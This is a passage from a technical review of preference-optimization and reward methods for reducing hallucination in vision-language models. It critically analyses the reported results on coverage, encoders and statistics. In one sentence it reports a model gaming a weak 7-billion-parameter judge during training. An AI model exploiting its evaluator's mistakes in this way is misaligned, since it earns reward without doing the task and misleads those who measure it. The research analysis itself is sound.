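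HSA-DPO automates the corrections. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, trained a model to flag hallucinated sentences and rate their severity from 1 to 3, then had LLaVA rewrite the answers. Their version of the DPO loss multiplies the rejected answer's term by the average severity, which gives worse hallucinations more weight. Most of the improvement came from the pairs, since ordinary DPO on the same data already lowered LLaVA's hallucination rate to 15.5%.

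We can estimate how much of each improvement comes from mentioning fewer objects. Suppose a model drops true and false objects from its captions in equal proportion, and hallucinated objects are spread randomly across captions. For *DA-DPO* (2026), the loss of coverage would lower the hallucination rate from 48.8% to about 43%, which is nearly the whole reported improvement. Ordinary DPO in the same study also lowered coverage, to 62.5%. For HSA-DPO, the loss of coverage would lower the rate from 36.4% to only about 34%, far above the actual 13.4%.

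HSA-DPO therefore removed mostly false objects, but it may have done so by making the model more cautious. A model with a stricter criterion for mentioning objects first drops those with the least evidence, and more of those are false. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, found a trade-off that looks like the result of such caution. Their method, CHAIR-DPO, samples two answers from the model and prefers the one in which an object detector finds the smaller share of hallucinated objects. That rule doesn't reward the model for mentioning more of the objects that are present. When they lowered $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.2, which let LLaVA-1.5-7B move further from its starting point, its hallucination rate fell from 18.4% to 14.7% and its coverage fell from 48.7% to 46.6%.

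Caution does not explain the results on Qwen-VL-Chat. Ordinary DPO reduced its hallucinated captions by more than a third without lowering coverage, and Silkie raised coverage while slightly lowering hallucinations. *Silkie* reports that its data particularly improves fine-grained perception, but the higher coverage could mean either that the model learned to recognize more objects or that it learned to mention more of the objects it already recognized.

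How developers build the pairs probably explains part of the difference between methods. If the preferred answer is the rejected one with its errors removed, a model can do well by leaving things out. Silkie's pairs compare complete answers from different models, so an answer can also win by describing more. An experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports this. When they replaced their sentence-level feedback with GPT-4V's feedback on whole answers, LLaVA's coverage rose from 51.0% to 53.6% and its hallucination rate fell from 36.4% to 27.3%. The starting model also matters, since their sentence-level pairs lowered LLaVA's coverage but left Qwen-VL-Chat's unchanged.

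GPT-4V hallucinated in 30.7% of its AMBER captions, more than twice the rate of the HSA-DPO model, but it mentioned 67.1% of the annotated objects, compared with 47.3% for the HSA-DPO model. In the comparison by Compagnoni and colleagues, a different fine-tuning method, REVERSE, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B its lowest hallucination rate, 10.2%, but cut its coverage of annotated objects from 51.7% to 26.9%.

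Khayatan and colleagues found the most extreme shortening when comparing three ways of building caption pairs for Qwen2-VL-7B. One method added a hint about the objects in the image to the prompt for only one of the two captions. The preferred captions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185. Training on these pairs alone shortened the model's captions by more than 70%. The shorter captions contained fewer hallucinations but left out much of the scene.

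The other two methods kept the lengths nearly equal, and the trained models wrote captions closer to the original length while still hallucinating less. One gave hints for both answers, which produced captions of 106 and 103 tokens. The other replaced a sentence in a finished caption with a false statement and let the model continue, which produced captions of 173 and 172 tokens. Equal length removes one shortcut, but the second method began its false statements with stock phrases such as "The composition highlights", which a model could learn to avoid without checking the image.

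## Preference pairs in which the image decides

Several methods stop a model from learning preferences from text cues by keeping the answer the same and changing the picture. Training then raises the answer's probability given the right picture relative to its probability given a wrong or damaged one.

### One answer and two pictures

Wang and colleagues developed mDPO after finding that DPO worked about as well without images as with them. Their method adds this term to DPO's loss:

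$$L_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, q)}\right)$$

Here $m_w$ is the original image and $m_l$ is one that fits the preferred answer $y_w$ less well. Both fractions use the same $y_w$.

Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.30 for a photograph of a blue banana and 0.25 for a version without the banana. If training doubles both probabilities, the loss stays at 0.693 because both have changed by the same factor. To lower the loss, training has to make "blue" depend more on the picture. For example, doubling the first probability and halving the second reduces the loss to 0.626 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

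But the model could also satisfy this term by learning to recognize a damaged picture and give any detailed answer a low probability, without learning to read the banana's colour. The choice of rejected pictures therefore matters. Wang and colleagues got their best results by "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image". This could mean that the crop keeps less than a fifth of the picture or removes less than a fifth. They also write that the crops contain too little visual information, which suggests the first.

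Trained with these crops, Bunny hallucinated objects in 27.0% of its answers on Object HalBench, a test of detailed descriptions. When the rejected pictures were unrelated photographs, the figure was 40.7%, not much better than the 44.3% after ordinary DPO. An unrelated photograph is easy to rule out, so the model may learn little from it. Removing mDPO's penalty for making the preferred answer less likely raised the figure to 34.3%, and removing the image term raised it to 40.3%.

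On MMHalBench, Bunny's average grade was 2.96 after mDPO and 2.28 after ordinary DPO. About half of this difference comes from one of the benchmark's eight question types, in which the questions contain false assumptions about the image. On those, Bunny's grade was 4.17 after mDPO and 1.50 after ordinary DPO. Khayatan and colleagues found that a model can learn to reject false assumptions without recognizing objects any better, so mDPO may have corrected decision errors here. On questions about attributes, such as colour, Bunny's grade fell from 3.92 before training to 3.08 after mDPO. Each type has only 12 questions, too few to establish a decline, but the grades give no sign that Bunny became better at reading attributes.

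On AMBER, Bunny's hallucination rate fell from 64.9% to 37.7%, and its coverage fell from 75.6% to 67.4%. If Bunny had dropped true and false objects from its captions in equal proportion, the loss of coverage would have lowered the hallucination rate only to about 61%, so it must have dropped mostly false objects. These tests cannot show whether it recognized objects better or applied a stricter criterion for mentioning doubtful ones. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to a model's existing weights, and do not say whether they added any to the vision encoder.

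### A picture for each answer

The image term has a mathematical flaw, which Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, set out to correct. The part of DPO's score that depends only on the input no longer cancels when the two pictures differ, so the exact loss would be

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(u + \beta \log \frac{Z(m_w, q)}{Z(m_l, q)}\right)$$

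where $u$ is the difference inside mDPO's image term and $Z$ is the normalizing constant from the reweighting formula. mDPO leaves out the second part. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, raise the same objection and argue that the omission shifts the decision boundary arbitrarily for each training example.

The objection is correct, but its practical importance is less clear. $Z$ depends on the reference model and the true reward, neither of which changes during training, so the missing term is a constant for each pair. Adding a constant $c$ changes the update's scaling factor from $\sigma(-u)$ to $\sigma(-u-c)$, but does not change the update's direction. mDPO may therefore make updates that are too large for some pairs and too small for others, but each pair still trains the model to make its answer depend on the image.

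The alternative that Liu, Song and colleagues propose, SymMPO, gives each picture its own preferred answer. If $y$ is the right answer for picture $m$ and $y'$ the right answer for a similar picture $m'$, the main new term is

$$L_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(m,y) - r(m,y')\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(m',y') - r(m',y)\big)$$

where $r$ is DPO's score for an answer. Each comparison uses a single picture, so $Z$ cancels. The term also blocks text shortcuts, because a general preference for $y$ helps with the first picture but hurts at least as much with the second.

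However, the full SymMPO loss also includes ordinary DPO pairs, which still allow text shortcuts. Both kinds of pair rely on a detailed caption of the picture written by a stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The language model DeepSeek-V3 uses the caption to sort the claims in the trained model's own answers into true and false ones, then writes a preferred answer from the true claims and a rejected answer from the false ones. The picture $m'$ is the one in the dataset that CLIP rates as most similar to $m$.

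The table compares LLaVA-1.5-7B models trained with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 picture–question pairs. It shows hallucination rates for the first two tests and accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions.

| | Before training | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, hallucination | 56.5% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| MMHalBench, hallucination | 56.2% | 49.0% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
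| AMBER yes/no questions, accuracy | 71.8% | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% |

The methods that vary the picture did much better than ordinary DPO on yes/no questions but worse on detailed descriptions. Liu, Song and colleagues blame noise in the Qwen captions, which often miss fine details. But ordinary DPO used preference pairs from the same captions, so noise alone does not explain why it did better on detailed descriptions.

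The new paired term also accounts for little of the gain on yes/no questions, since accuracy without it was still 81.7%. On MMHalBench, removing it raised the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 50.0%, a difference of seven answers out of 96. These tests score only final answers, so they do not show which stage improved. The main text does not specify whether the encoder was trainable.

Similar photographs can still differ in many ways. If $m$ shows a banana on a table and $m'$ shows one in a shop, a model can match each answer to its picture from the background alone. Deng, Zou and colleagues avoid this by editing one detail of a picture. If the rejected answer calls a blue banana yellow, for example, an image editor makes the banana yellow and leaves the rest unchanged. They made 19,453 such examples, more than half of them about attributes. To make $Z$ cancel, they show the model both pictures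 together and tell it which one to answer about. They report that the edited pictures improved their own preference method and several others. These pairs are a better way to train recognition than crops or similar photographs because little besides the edited detail differs.

### Enhanced, erased and noisy pictures

P²-DPO, from Zhang, Li and colleagues, makes preference pairs without human labels or a stronger model. It is meant to correct failures of perceptual processing, in which the model has captured the evidence but still answers wrongly. The method is based on a distinction between these and failures of perception, in which the encoder cannot supply the necessary detail or the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

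The second category includes more than decision errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues use a model's attention to the right region as one sign that it has captured the evidence, but a model can attend to a word without recognizing it. Some of these failures are therefore recognition errors that arise after the encoder.

The first kind of pair starts with a prompt that tells the model to locate the relevant region before answering. An algorithm tries windows of several sizes on the resulting attention map and picks the one that stands out most from its surroundings. The model then generates the preferred answer from the whole picture plus an enlarged view of that region, using a dedicated prompt, and the rejected answer from the picture with the region partly erased. DPO compares the two answers using the original picture, so the model learns to answer as if it had the enlarged view.

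The second kind of pair uses random noise. The rejected answer is the model's response to a noisy copy of the picture. The preferred answer comes mainly from the clean picture, but at each word the method multiplies the clean picture's logits by 1.1 and subtracts 0.1 times the noisy picture's logits, which favours words that the clean picture supports more strongly. Training then shows the model only the noisy picture and rewards the preferred answer.

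A further term, the calibration loss, makes the preferred answer more likely with the enlarged view than with the region erased. As in mDPO, only the image differs between the two cases. The rejected answer enters this term only through the fixed reference model, so it affects the size of the update but not its direction.

Because the model writes both answers, the preferred one can be wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues removed 287 of their 5,733 pairs with a filter based on the answers' probabilities. They also used another model to compare the answers with human ones, and it flagged 510 pairs in which the preferred answer was poor or the preference was reversed. The filter had removed 236 of these, so about 5% of the remaining training pairs have a suspect label.

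Two experiments test P²-DPO more directly than a hallucination benchmark does. The first uses TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, to measure how much more attention LLaVA-1.5-7B gives to the area containing the answer than to the rest of the picture. P²-DPO raised this ratio from 14.7 to 18.7, compared with 15.6 after ordinary DPO on human corrections. These figures match the paper's results for layer 14 alone. The average over all layers rose only from 5.54 to 5.64, so the overall improvement in search looks small.

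Accuracy is more informative. On questions where the ratio was above 14, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.1% with P²-DPO and fell to 65.7% with ordinary DPO. The model was already attending to the right area, so the improvement is more likely in recognition or decision than in search. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues do not say whether they used the same questions for each model. If they selected questions by each model's attention, the trained model's set may have included easier questions.

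The second experiment adds noise to the pictures in POPE. With moderate noise, the trained model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was more than four points higher than the original model's. This tests recognition under poor conditions, but the training used the same type of noise, and F1 can also rise when a model changes how readily it answers "yes". A fairer test would use other kinds of image damage and report hit and false-alarm rates.

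On ordinary pictures, P²-DPO lowered LLaVA's hallucination rate on AMBER from 36.4% to 26.7%, compared with 34.5% after ordinary DPO. In the ablation experiments, the rate was 29.3% for what appears to be the same trained model and 33.1% without the calibration loss. By these figures, most of the advantage over ordinary DPO depended on that loss, which compares pictures. The rate fell less for newer models, from 29.0% to 24.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 39.1% to 38.2% for the 3-billion-parameter version. Zhang, Li and colleagues do not report coverage, so some of these reductions may have come from models describing less of each picture.

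Training changed only LoRA matrices in the language model's attention layers and left the encoder unchanged. If the gain on TextVQA is real, it must come from the language model making better use of vectors that the encoder already supplied.

### Removing the most important part of the picture

Feng and colleagues (August 2026) argue that models often fail to tell a picture from a copy with its critical content removed, both before and after ordinary DPO. Their evidence from the models' vectors is weak, but the failure they describe would explain why a model can ignore a picture during training. They use "across-image insensitivity" for a preference between two answers that hardly changes with the picture, and "within-image insensitivity" for a model's inability to favour the right answer even with the right picture.

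PEA-DPO is meant to remove the most important content from a picture. It makes 30 versions of the picture, each with a random 9% masked, and keeps the one whose CLIP vector differs most from the original's, on the assumption that this mask has hidden something important. That is plausible for the picture's main subject, but CLIP is not given the question, so the mask may miss the detail that the answer depends on.

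The version of the method that Feng and colleagues tested replaces DPO's logistic function with fixed targets. If $\ell(y \mid m)$ is the average log probability per token of answer $y$, the loss is

$$\max\!\big(0,\ 1.5 - [\ell(y_w \mid m_w) - \ell(y_l \mid m_w)]\big) + 0.2\,\max\!\big(0,\ 4.5 - [\ell(y_w \mid m_w) - \ell(y_w \mid m_l)]\big)$$

A log probability cannot exceed zero, so the model can meet the second target only if the tokens of a good answer have an average probability of about 1% or less with the masked picture. Many of those tokens, such as "the", do not depend on the hidden content. The model may approach the target most easily by detecting the mask and making every normal answer unlikely.

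The comparison with other rejected pictures also suggests that hiding key content matters only a little. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER was 10.3% after training with the selected masks, 11.3% with random crops, 12.5% with rotated pictures and 12.3% with black ones. All four rates are far below the model's 36.4% before this training, so most of the reduction does not depend on the model detecting which part of the picture is missing.

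Coverage fell from 51.0% to 46.7%. Omitting true and false objects equally would have lowered the hallucination rate only to about 34%. But Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model tends to avoid uncertain statements, so a stricter criterion for what it mentions may explain much of the remaining reduction. With the 13-billion-parameter version, the hallucination rate fell to 12.8% and coverage was 50.0%, so hallucination can fall a lot without lowering coverage much. The hallucination tests again measure only the answers. Feng and colleagues report full-parameter training, which would normally include the encoder, but they do not test the encoder separately.

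### Disabling the heads that locate objects

In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to train search with DPO. They first looked for the attention heads that a model uses to find the object a question refers to. They had models draw a box around a described object and scored each head by how much attention it gave to the correct area while the model wrote the box's coordinates, averaged over 200 examples.

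Disabling the 20 highest-scoring of the 784 attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B reduced its accuracy on RefCOCO, a standard test of locating described objects in images, from 86.2% to 7.5%. Disabling 20 random heads left it at 86.1%. Without the high-scoring heads, the model still wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place. Disabling the same heads also lowered accuracy on a counting test from 83.9% to 61.5% and on questions about attributes from 63.8% to 40.5%. These drops show that the model needs these heads, which attention maps alone could not show. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the top 20 heads were in layers 17 to 23, close to the layers where Gandikota and colleagues found heads that match a word to a panel.

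Park and colleagues then used the heads to make preference pairs. The preferred answer was the model's normal box, and the rejected answer was the box it drew with the 20 heads disabled. They trained the intact model on 6,000 such pairs with ordinary DPO. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.78 percentage points across three sets of object-location tasks. For the four models they studied most closely, that would correct about 4% to 8% of the remaining errors. As a control, they trained another copy using rejected answers from a model with 20 random heads disabled. The control copy's accuracy improved less.

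The preferred and rejected answers are both valid boxes, so a model cannot choose between them by length or style. It might still learn that the disabled model tends to draw boxes of a certain size or in a certain place. A more serious limit is that the preferred box comes from the model itself. If the model normally picks the wrong object, training on the pair reinforces that mistake, so the training mostly reinforces searches that already succeed.

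The random-head control is also weak, because disabling random heads hardly changes a model's accuracy. The two boxes in a control pair are therefore often nearly the same and give DPO little to learn from. The comparison shows that clearly wrong boxes are more useful as rejected answers than nearly identical ones, but not that the wrong boxes have to come from disabling these particular heads. A better control would use rejected boxes of the same size in random places.

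The experiment measures search, because a correct answer requires the right location. The training updated all parameters, which would include the encoder's. Park and colleagues do not report whether the training changed the heads or improved other tasks, such as counting.

### Results outside hallucination benchmarks

If training improves search or recognition, a model should also do better on questions unrelated to hallucination. The table shows the available results on general visual tests. MMStar has 1,500 questions about six kinds of ability, AI2D covers diagrams, and MMMU covers academic subjects. MMVP uses pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically, so it comes closest to testing recognition. The models are versions of LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder is a version of CLIP.

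| Training | Test | Before | After ordinary DPO | After this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO, 7B | MMStar | 33.3% | 33.4% | 34.2% |
| mDPO, 13B | MMStar | 33.1% | 33.0% | 35.0% |
| SymMPO, 7B | MMStar | 33.3% | 33.4% | 34.8% |
| SymMPO, 13B | MMStar | 33.1% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| PEA-DPO, 7B | MMStar | 30.3% | not tested | 32.8% |
| PEA-DPO, 7B | AI2D | 49.1% | not tested | 51.9% |
| PEA-DPO, 7B | MMMU, test questions | 35.3% | not tested | 33.4% |
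| mDPO, 7B | MMVP | 60.7% | 62.7% | 58.3% |

The gains on MMStar are consistent but small. Feng et al. and Liu, Song et al. report scores for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA before preference training that differ by three points, which is more than any training method gained. PEA-DPO's results include no comparison with ordinary DPO, so its improvement on diagrams may come from the preferred answers or from varying the image.

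The MMVP result comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*. They retrained LLaVA on human corrections with several methods. mDPO also did worse than ordinary DPO on MMHalBench, with a hallucination rate of 49.8% compared with 37.5%. Wang and colleagues found the opposite with Bunny, so the benefit of mDPO's image term seems to depend on the model or the data.

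MMVP has 300 questions, so mDPO's drop from 60.7% to 58.3% is only seven answers and could be chance. CHiP, which also includes a preference between pictures, fell further, to 52.3%. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that a single rejected picture trains a model to avoid only one kind of mistake. Their method compares the right picture with three others, chosen to differ from it in various ways, such as in object, colour or layout. It scored 63.0% on MMVP, one answer more than ordinary DPO.

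## Whether rewarding answers improves perception

Scores on final answers cannot show whether training has changed what a vision encoder captures, so Song and colleagues tested the encoders directly. They trained whole models with DPO or supervised fine-tuning, detached the encoders, and measured how much information a simple classifier could extract from their output. The encoders from the DPO models did better, which is the best evidence that preference optimization can change perception as well as the choice of answer. But the comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, so DPO may have improved the encoders or only damaged them less.

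Other studies address the same question for outcome-reward training. This section covers them later because a result for one kind of training may not hold for the other.

### Encoders trained with DPO

Song and colleagues combined Qwen2.5 language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with SigLIP2 encoders of several sizes. They first trained every weight on 3.2 million ordinary examples. Then they used 20,000 preference pairs to train two copies of each model, one to learn from both answers through DPO and the other to reproduce only the preferred answers. Every weight stayed trainable, so either method could change the encoder.

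Next, they froze the encoder and projector and trained a linear classifier on their output to recognize objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a model with 1.5 billion language parameters, the classifier was right 48.5% of the time after fine-tuning and 50.5% after DPO. In a second test, a small network labelled each patch of an image with what it showed. It scored 30.2% after fine-tuning and 30.9% after DPO. DPO scored higher on this test with all six encoders they tried, by 1.1 points for a version of CLIP.

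These gaps are small, but a stricter criterion or shorter answers cannot explain them, because the classifiers read the vectors directly.

The models' answers also differed. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, DPO beat fine-tuning by 4.2 points on questions about text and charts and by 2.4 on tests that depend heavily on vision, but by only about 0.3 on questions that depend on knowledge. On POPE, the reported precision and recall imply that the smallest model had a hit rate of 82.1% and a false-alarm rate of 5.5% after DPO, compared with 79.6% and 9.1% after fine-tuning. A shift in criterion can't both raise hits and lower false alarms, and $d'$ was 2.52 after DPO and 2.16 after fine-tuning. In the next larger model, the $d'$ values were 2.52 and 2.42, and the hit rate was slightly lower after DPO, so caution explains part of that difference.

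Song and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image the training signal reaches. For the question about curtains on a window, DPO's gradients concentrated on the relevant part of the image, while those from fine-tuning were scattered. This fits the way DPO cancels the words that both answers share. When the prompt asked for a description of the whole image, both methods spread their gradients across it. The evidence is a handful of images, each from a run on a single example, so it only illustrates a possible mechanism.

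### Whether DPO improved the encoder or harmed it less

Song and colleagues do not report the encoder's probe score after the first stage, before DPO or fine-tuning. Published ImageNet scores for SigLIP2 cannot replace it, because Song and colleagues' test was a quick version with 50,000 images and read the vectors after the projector, so the remaining evidence is indirect.

Some of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning did damage. After training on 3,000 examples, the DPO version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 60.4% on 16 benchmarks, and the fine-tuned version averaged 56.4%. On a test of depth and distance, the DPO version scored 57.2% and the fine-tuned version 41.7%. At the batch size used, one pass through 3,000 examples takes about a dozen updates, and DPO's learning rate was a fifth of the one for fine-tuning. So few small updates are unlikely to have improved the DPO model's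 score by 15 points, so the fine-tuned model probably got worse. With 40,000 examples, the fine-tuned version reached 59.1% on the same test, close to the DPO version's 61.3%.

The training data also suited DPO better. When 80% of the examples had long answers or special formatting, the fine-tuned model's average fell from 62.2% to 53.2%, but the DPO model's held steady. Keeping only examples with preferred answers under 30 words reduced DPO's lead from 1.9 points to 0.8 in one model and from 1.7 to 0.5 in another. Much of DPO's advantage in answering therefore seems to come from harming performance less than fine-tuning does.

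The encoder's ImageNet probe score rose with more DPO data but not with more fine-tuning data. This suggests that DPO improves the encoder. If it only damaged the encoder less than fine-tuning does, more DPO data should have left the score flat or lowered it. The improvement probably has limits, since the DPO model's benchmark average peaked at 61.4% with 60,000 pairs and dropped to 54.7% with 150,000, though Song and colleagues kept the other settings fixed and suggest that adjusting them would help.

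They also froze each trained encoder and trained a new language model with it. This experiment does include the original encoders. The table gives average scores on the same 16 benchmarks.

| Encoder | Original | First stage, then fine-tuning | First stage, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 400 million parameters | 50.9% | 52.2% | 53.2% |
| SigLIP2, 400 million parameters | 52.4% | 54.6% | 55.6% |
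| SigLIP2, 1 billion parameters | 53.9% | 55.4% | 56.7% |

The DPO-trained encoders beat the originals by 2.3 to 3.2 points, but they had also been through the first stage of training, on 3 million examples. The fine-tuned encoders went through the same stage and gained more than half as much. DPO therefore beat fine-tuning by only about one point, and that difference too could mean either that DPO improved the encoders or that it avoided harm caused by fine-tuning.

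Song and colleagues say that they reused the first layer of the trained projector in these experiments, so some of the gain over the original encoder may come from that layer. In a test without it, they list an average of 52.4% for the DPO-trained SigLIP2 encoder, the same as for the original. The four category scores also match the original's, but in a different order, so the row is probably mislabelled. If the row is correct, the whole gain comes from the projector layer.

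DPO with a trainable encoder probably improves the encoder a little. The data-scaling result is the main reason to think so, but a single probe score from before the second stage would be stronger evidence than all of this inference.

### Perception errors after outcome-reward training

Song and colleagues found a similar gap with outcome rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with either GRPO or fine-tuning. The encoder scored 53.9% on the ImageNet probe after GRPO and 52.0% after fine-tuning, again with no score from before training. Here too, GRPO may well have damaged the encoder less than fine-tuning did, rather than improved it. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* taught Qwen2.5-VL models to solve jigsaw puzzles. The models learned quickly with supervised fine-tuning but forgot much of what they knew, while with reinforcement learning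 they learned more slowly and kept their earlier knowledge.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, compared models before and after training. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems, rewarding only correct answers and proper format. They then read the models' written solutions to 50 problems from MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, and looked for mistakes about what the picture showed.

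Xiao and colleagues compared the versions before and after training using McNemar's test. The test considers only the problems that one version read correctly and the other misread, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Each model had six such problems, which split 5 to 1 for Qwen2-VL ($p = 0.22$) and 4 to 2 for Qwen2.5-VL ($p = 0.69$). They conclude that outcome rewards do not effectively improve perception.

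The test had little chance of finding a significant difference, because with six informative problems only a 6-to-0 split gives a $p$ below 0.05. If the larger numbers count improvements, as seems likely, the trained models misread four and two fewer pictures out of 50, respectively. These differences are compatible with no effect, but also with a useful one.

Their explanation for why outcome rewards might fail is more persuasive than their test. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B describes a right triangle that is not in the diagram but still reaches the correct answer. Rewarding the answer then reinforces the whole solution, including the false description. Perception errors also remained common after training, accounting for 72% and 78% of the wrong answers they examined from MathVista.

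### Rewarding correct descriptions

Xiao and colleagues tried to solve this by rewarding correct statements about the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote solutions to the geometry problems, and another model extracted the visual facts from the solutions that reached the right answer, such as "GE = 10". This left 1,442 problems. During training, a judging model checked which of the $m$ facts for a problem appeared in each response, and the extra reward was

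$$r_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} o_j$$

where $o_j$ is 1 if the response correctly includes fact $j$ and 0 otherwise.

After this training, 12 of the same 50 problems were informative, and they split 10 to 2 ($p = 0.04$). Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the new reward improves perception where the old one did not. But a significant result and a nonsignificant one may not differ reliably from each other, and chance could easily produce a difference like the one between 10 to 2 and 4 to 2.

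The benchmarks suggest that the perception reward adds a modest benefit. Across eight of them, the full method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average by about 5.5 points, and the same training without the perception reward raised it by about 4. The largest difference was on MMMU, where the model scored 60.8% with the perception reward and 57.2% without it.

It is also unclear whether the model learned to perceive more or only to state more of what it already perceived. A model that has already registered that GE is 10 can earn the extra reward just by stating it, which may also help it reason. The reward includes no penalty for false statements. Its usefulness also depends heavily on the judge. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the perception reward rose quickly and then levelled off, a sign that the model was exploiting the judge's mistakes. Accuracy on one benchmark fell to 46.1%, below the untrained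 model's 47.4%.

### Training on questions the model fails to see

*From Seeing to Thinking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the questions rather than the reward. A language model wrote questions from detailed captions of 15,000 photographs. The researchers kept a question only if a vision-language model answered it wrongly from the picture but correctly from the caption. This excludes errors caused by missing knowledge or faulty reasoning, but not every decision error, because a model that calls a blue banana yellow may well answer correctly when a caption says "blue".

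They trained models on these questions with outcome rewards, then on text-only reasoning and finally on visual reasoning. For comparison, they replaced the first stage with supervised fine-tuning on captions. Unlike the encoder probes, this study includes the starting scores. The table shows average scores after all three stages on four benchmarks that emphasize perception.

| Model | Before training | Captions first | Outcome rewards first |
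|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.3% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.2% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Models trained with outcome rewards scored slightly higher than the starting model, while those trained with captions scored slightly lower or no higher. The gains from outcome rewards varied by benchmark. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 70.9% to 74.5% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, but barely changed on POPE (88.1% to 87.9%).

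Wu and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for perception errors in Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning on 3,044 problems. It found them in 857 responses before staged training and 781 afterwards, a 9% reduction. Claude's judgments matched people's in 33 of 40 checked cases. Training on the same data mixed together left 805 responses with errors, which Wu and colleagues cite in favour of separate stages. However, they updated the encoder only in the staged training, which could explain the difference.

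### Which layers carry the gains

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses three tests to examine public models from three training recipes, each with one version after supervised fine-tuning and another after outcome rewards. The vision test counts a question only if the model answers correctly with the picture and wrongly with a black image. The alignment test requires a correct answer both from the picture and from a written description of it. The third test is mathematics without pictures.

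| Recipe | Vision | Alignment | Text-only mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47% → 42% | 55% → 61% | 78% → 78% |
| MMR1 | 44% → 50% | 46% → 54% | 60% → 62% |
| Revisual | 40% → 35% | 56% → 59% | 81% → 88% |

The arrows show the change from fine-tuning to outcome rewards. Only alignment improved in all three recipes, and Li and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards mainly improve how models reason with the visual information they extract.

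The tests separate these abilities less fully than their names suggest. A model that gets better at guessing from the question alone will answer more questions correctly with a black image, which lowers its vision score even if it sees as well as before. Alignment scores can rise because the model reasons better about both pictures and descriptions. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests that each test may have 100 questions. If so, most of these changes are within sampling error.

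Li and colleagues divided the language model into early, middle and late thirds and copied some thirds from the outcome-reward version into the fine-tuned one to locate the gains. Copying the middle and late thirds raised alignment by 3 to 5 points and text-only mathematics by 1 to 4, while vision changed by −5, −7 and +2.

But other combinations did about as well. Copying the early and middle thirds raised alignment by 2 to 8 points and never lowered the mathematics score. In the MMR1 recipe, copying only the early third raised the mathematics score by 19 points, although the complete outcome-reward model gained only 2. A merged model can evidently behave in ways that neither parent does, so these results are weak evidence about where in the model the improvements from training are located.

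Freezing layers during training is a more direct test. With all layers trainable, outcome rewards raised alignment from 21% to 29% and mathematics from 26% to 34%. With the late third frozen, the scores reached 27% and 34%. Li and colleagues write that freezing these layers eliminates the gains, but by their figures the model kept three quarters of the alignment gain and all of the mathematics gain. Freezing the middle third had the most striking effect on vision, which ended at 25%, compared with 33% after normal training.

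Even a firm result for the middle and late layers would not rule out better search, because the heads that Gandikota and colleagues and Park and colleagues linked to finding the right panel or object in Qwen3-VL-8B are in its middle third. Li and colleagues found that outcome rewards increased attention from the written reasoning to the picture in the middle and late layers with all three recipes. This could reflect improved search, but the increase alone does not show that the attention went to the right part of the picture.

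### What models learn without pictures

In experiments by Ye and colleagues, training on geometry with grey canvases gave the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL 52% of the normal gain and the 7-billion-parameter version 78% (95% confidence interval 64% to 92%).

The researchers traced this gain with pairs of synthetic images, counting a pair only if the model got both answers right. When the picture marked the value to be read, the smaller model's score rose 14.3 points after training on geometry with real images and 13.8 points after training on grey canvases. When the question named a point and the model had to find it, the score rose 1.8 points after training with real images and fell 2.8 points after training on grey canvases.

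Ordinary geometry training thus made the smaller model better at reporting a value it had been directed to, and the training pictures contributed almost nothing. The encoder was frozen and every grey canvas looked the same, so the model could not have learned new visual distinctions from the canvases. It most likely learned to make better use of information it could already extract, which would correct decision errors. The 7-billion-parameter model did learn something from the pictures. Its score for finding and reading named points rose by 3.5 points with real images (the confidence interval excludes zero) and by 1.2 with grey canvases (not significant).

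The same kind of training can also make search worse. In both 400-step geometry runs, the smaller model's accuracy on named points was below its starting level from step 200 onwards. Unlike the shorter runs, these also let the encoder change, included problems that the researchers had previously filtered out, and rewarded format as well as correctness, so the decline could come from any of these differences or from the longer training.

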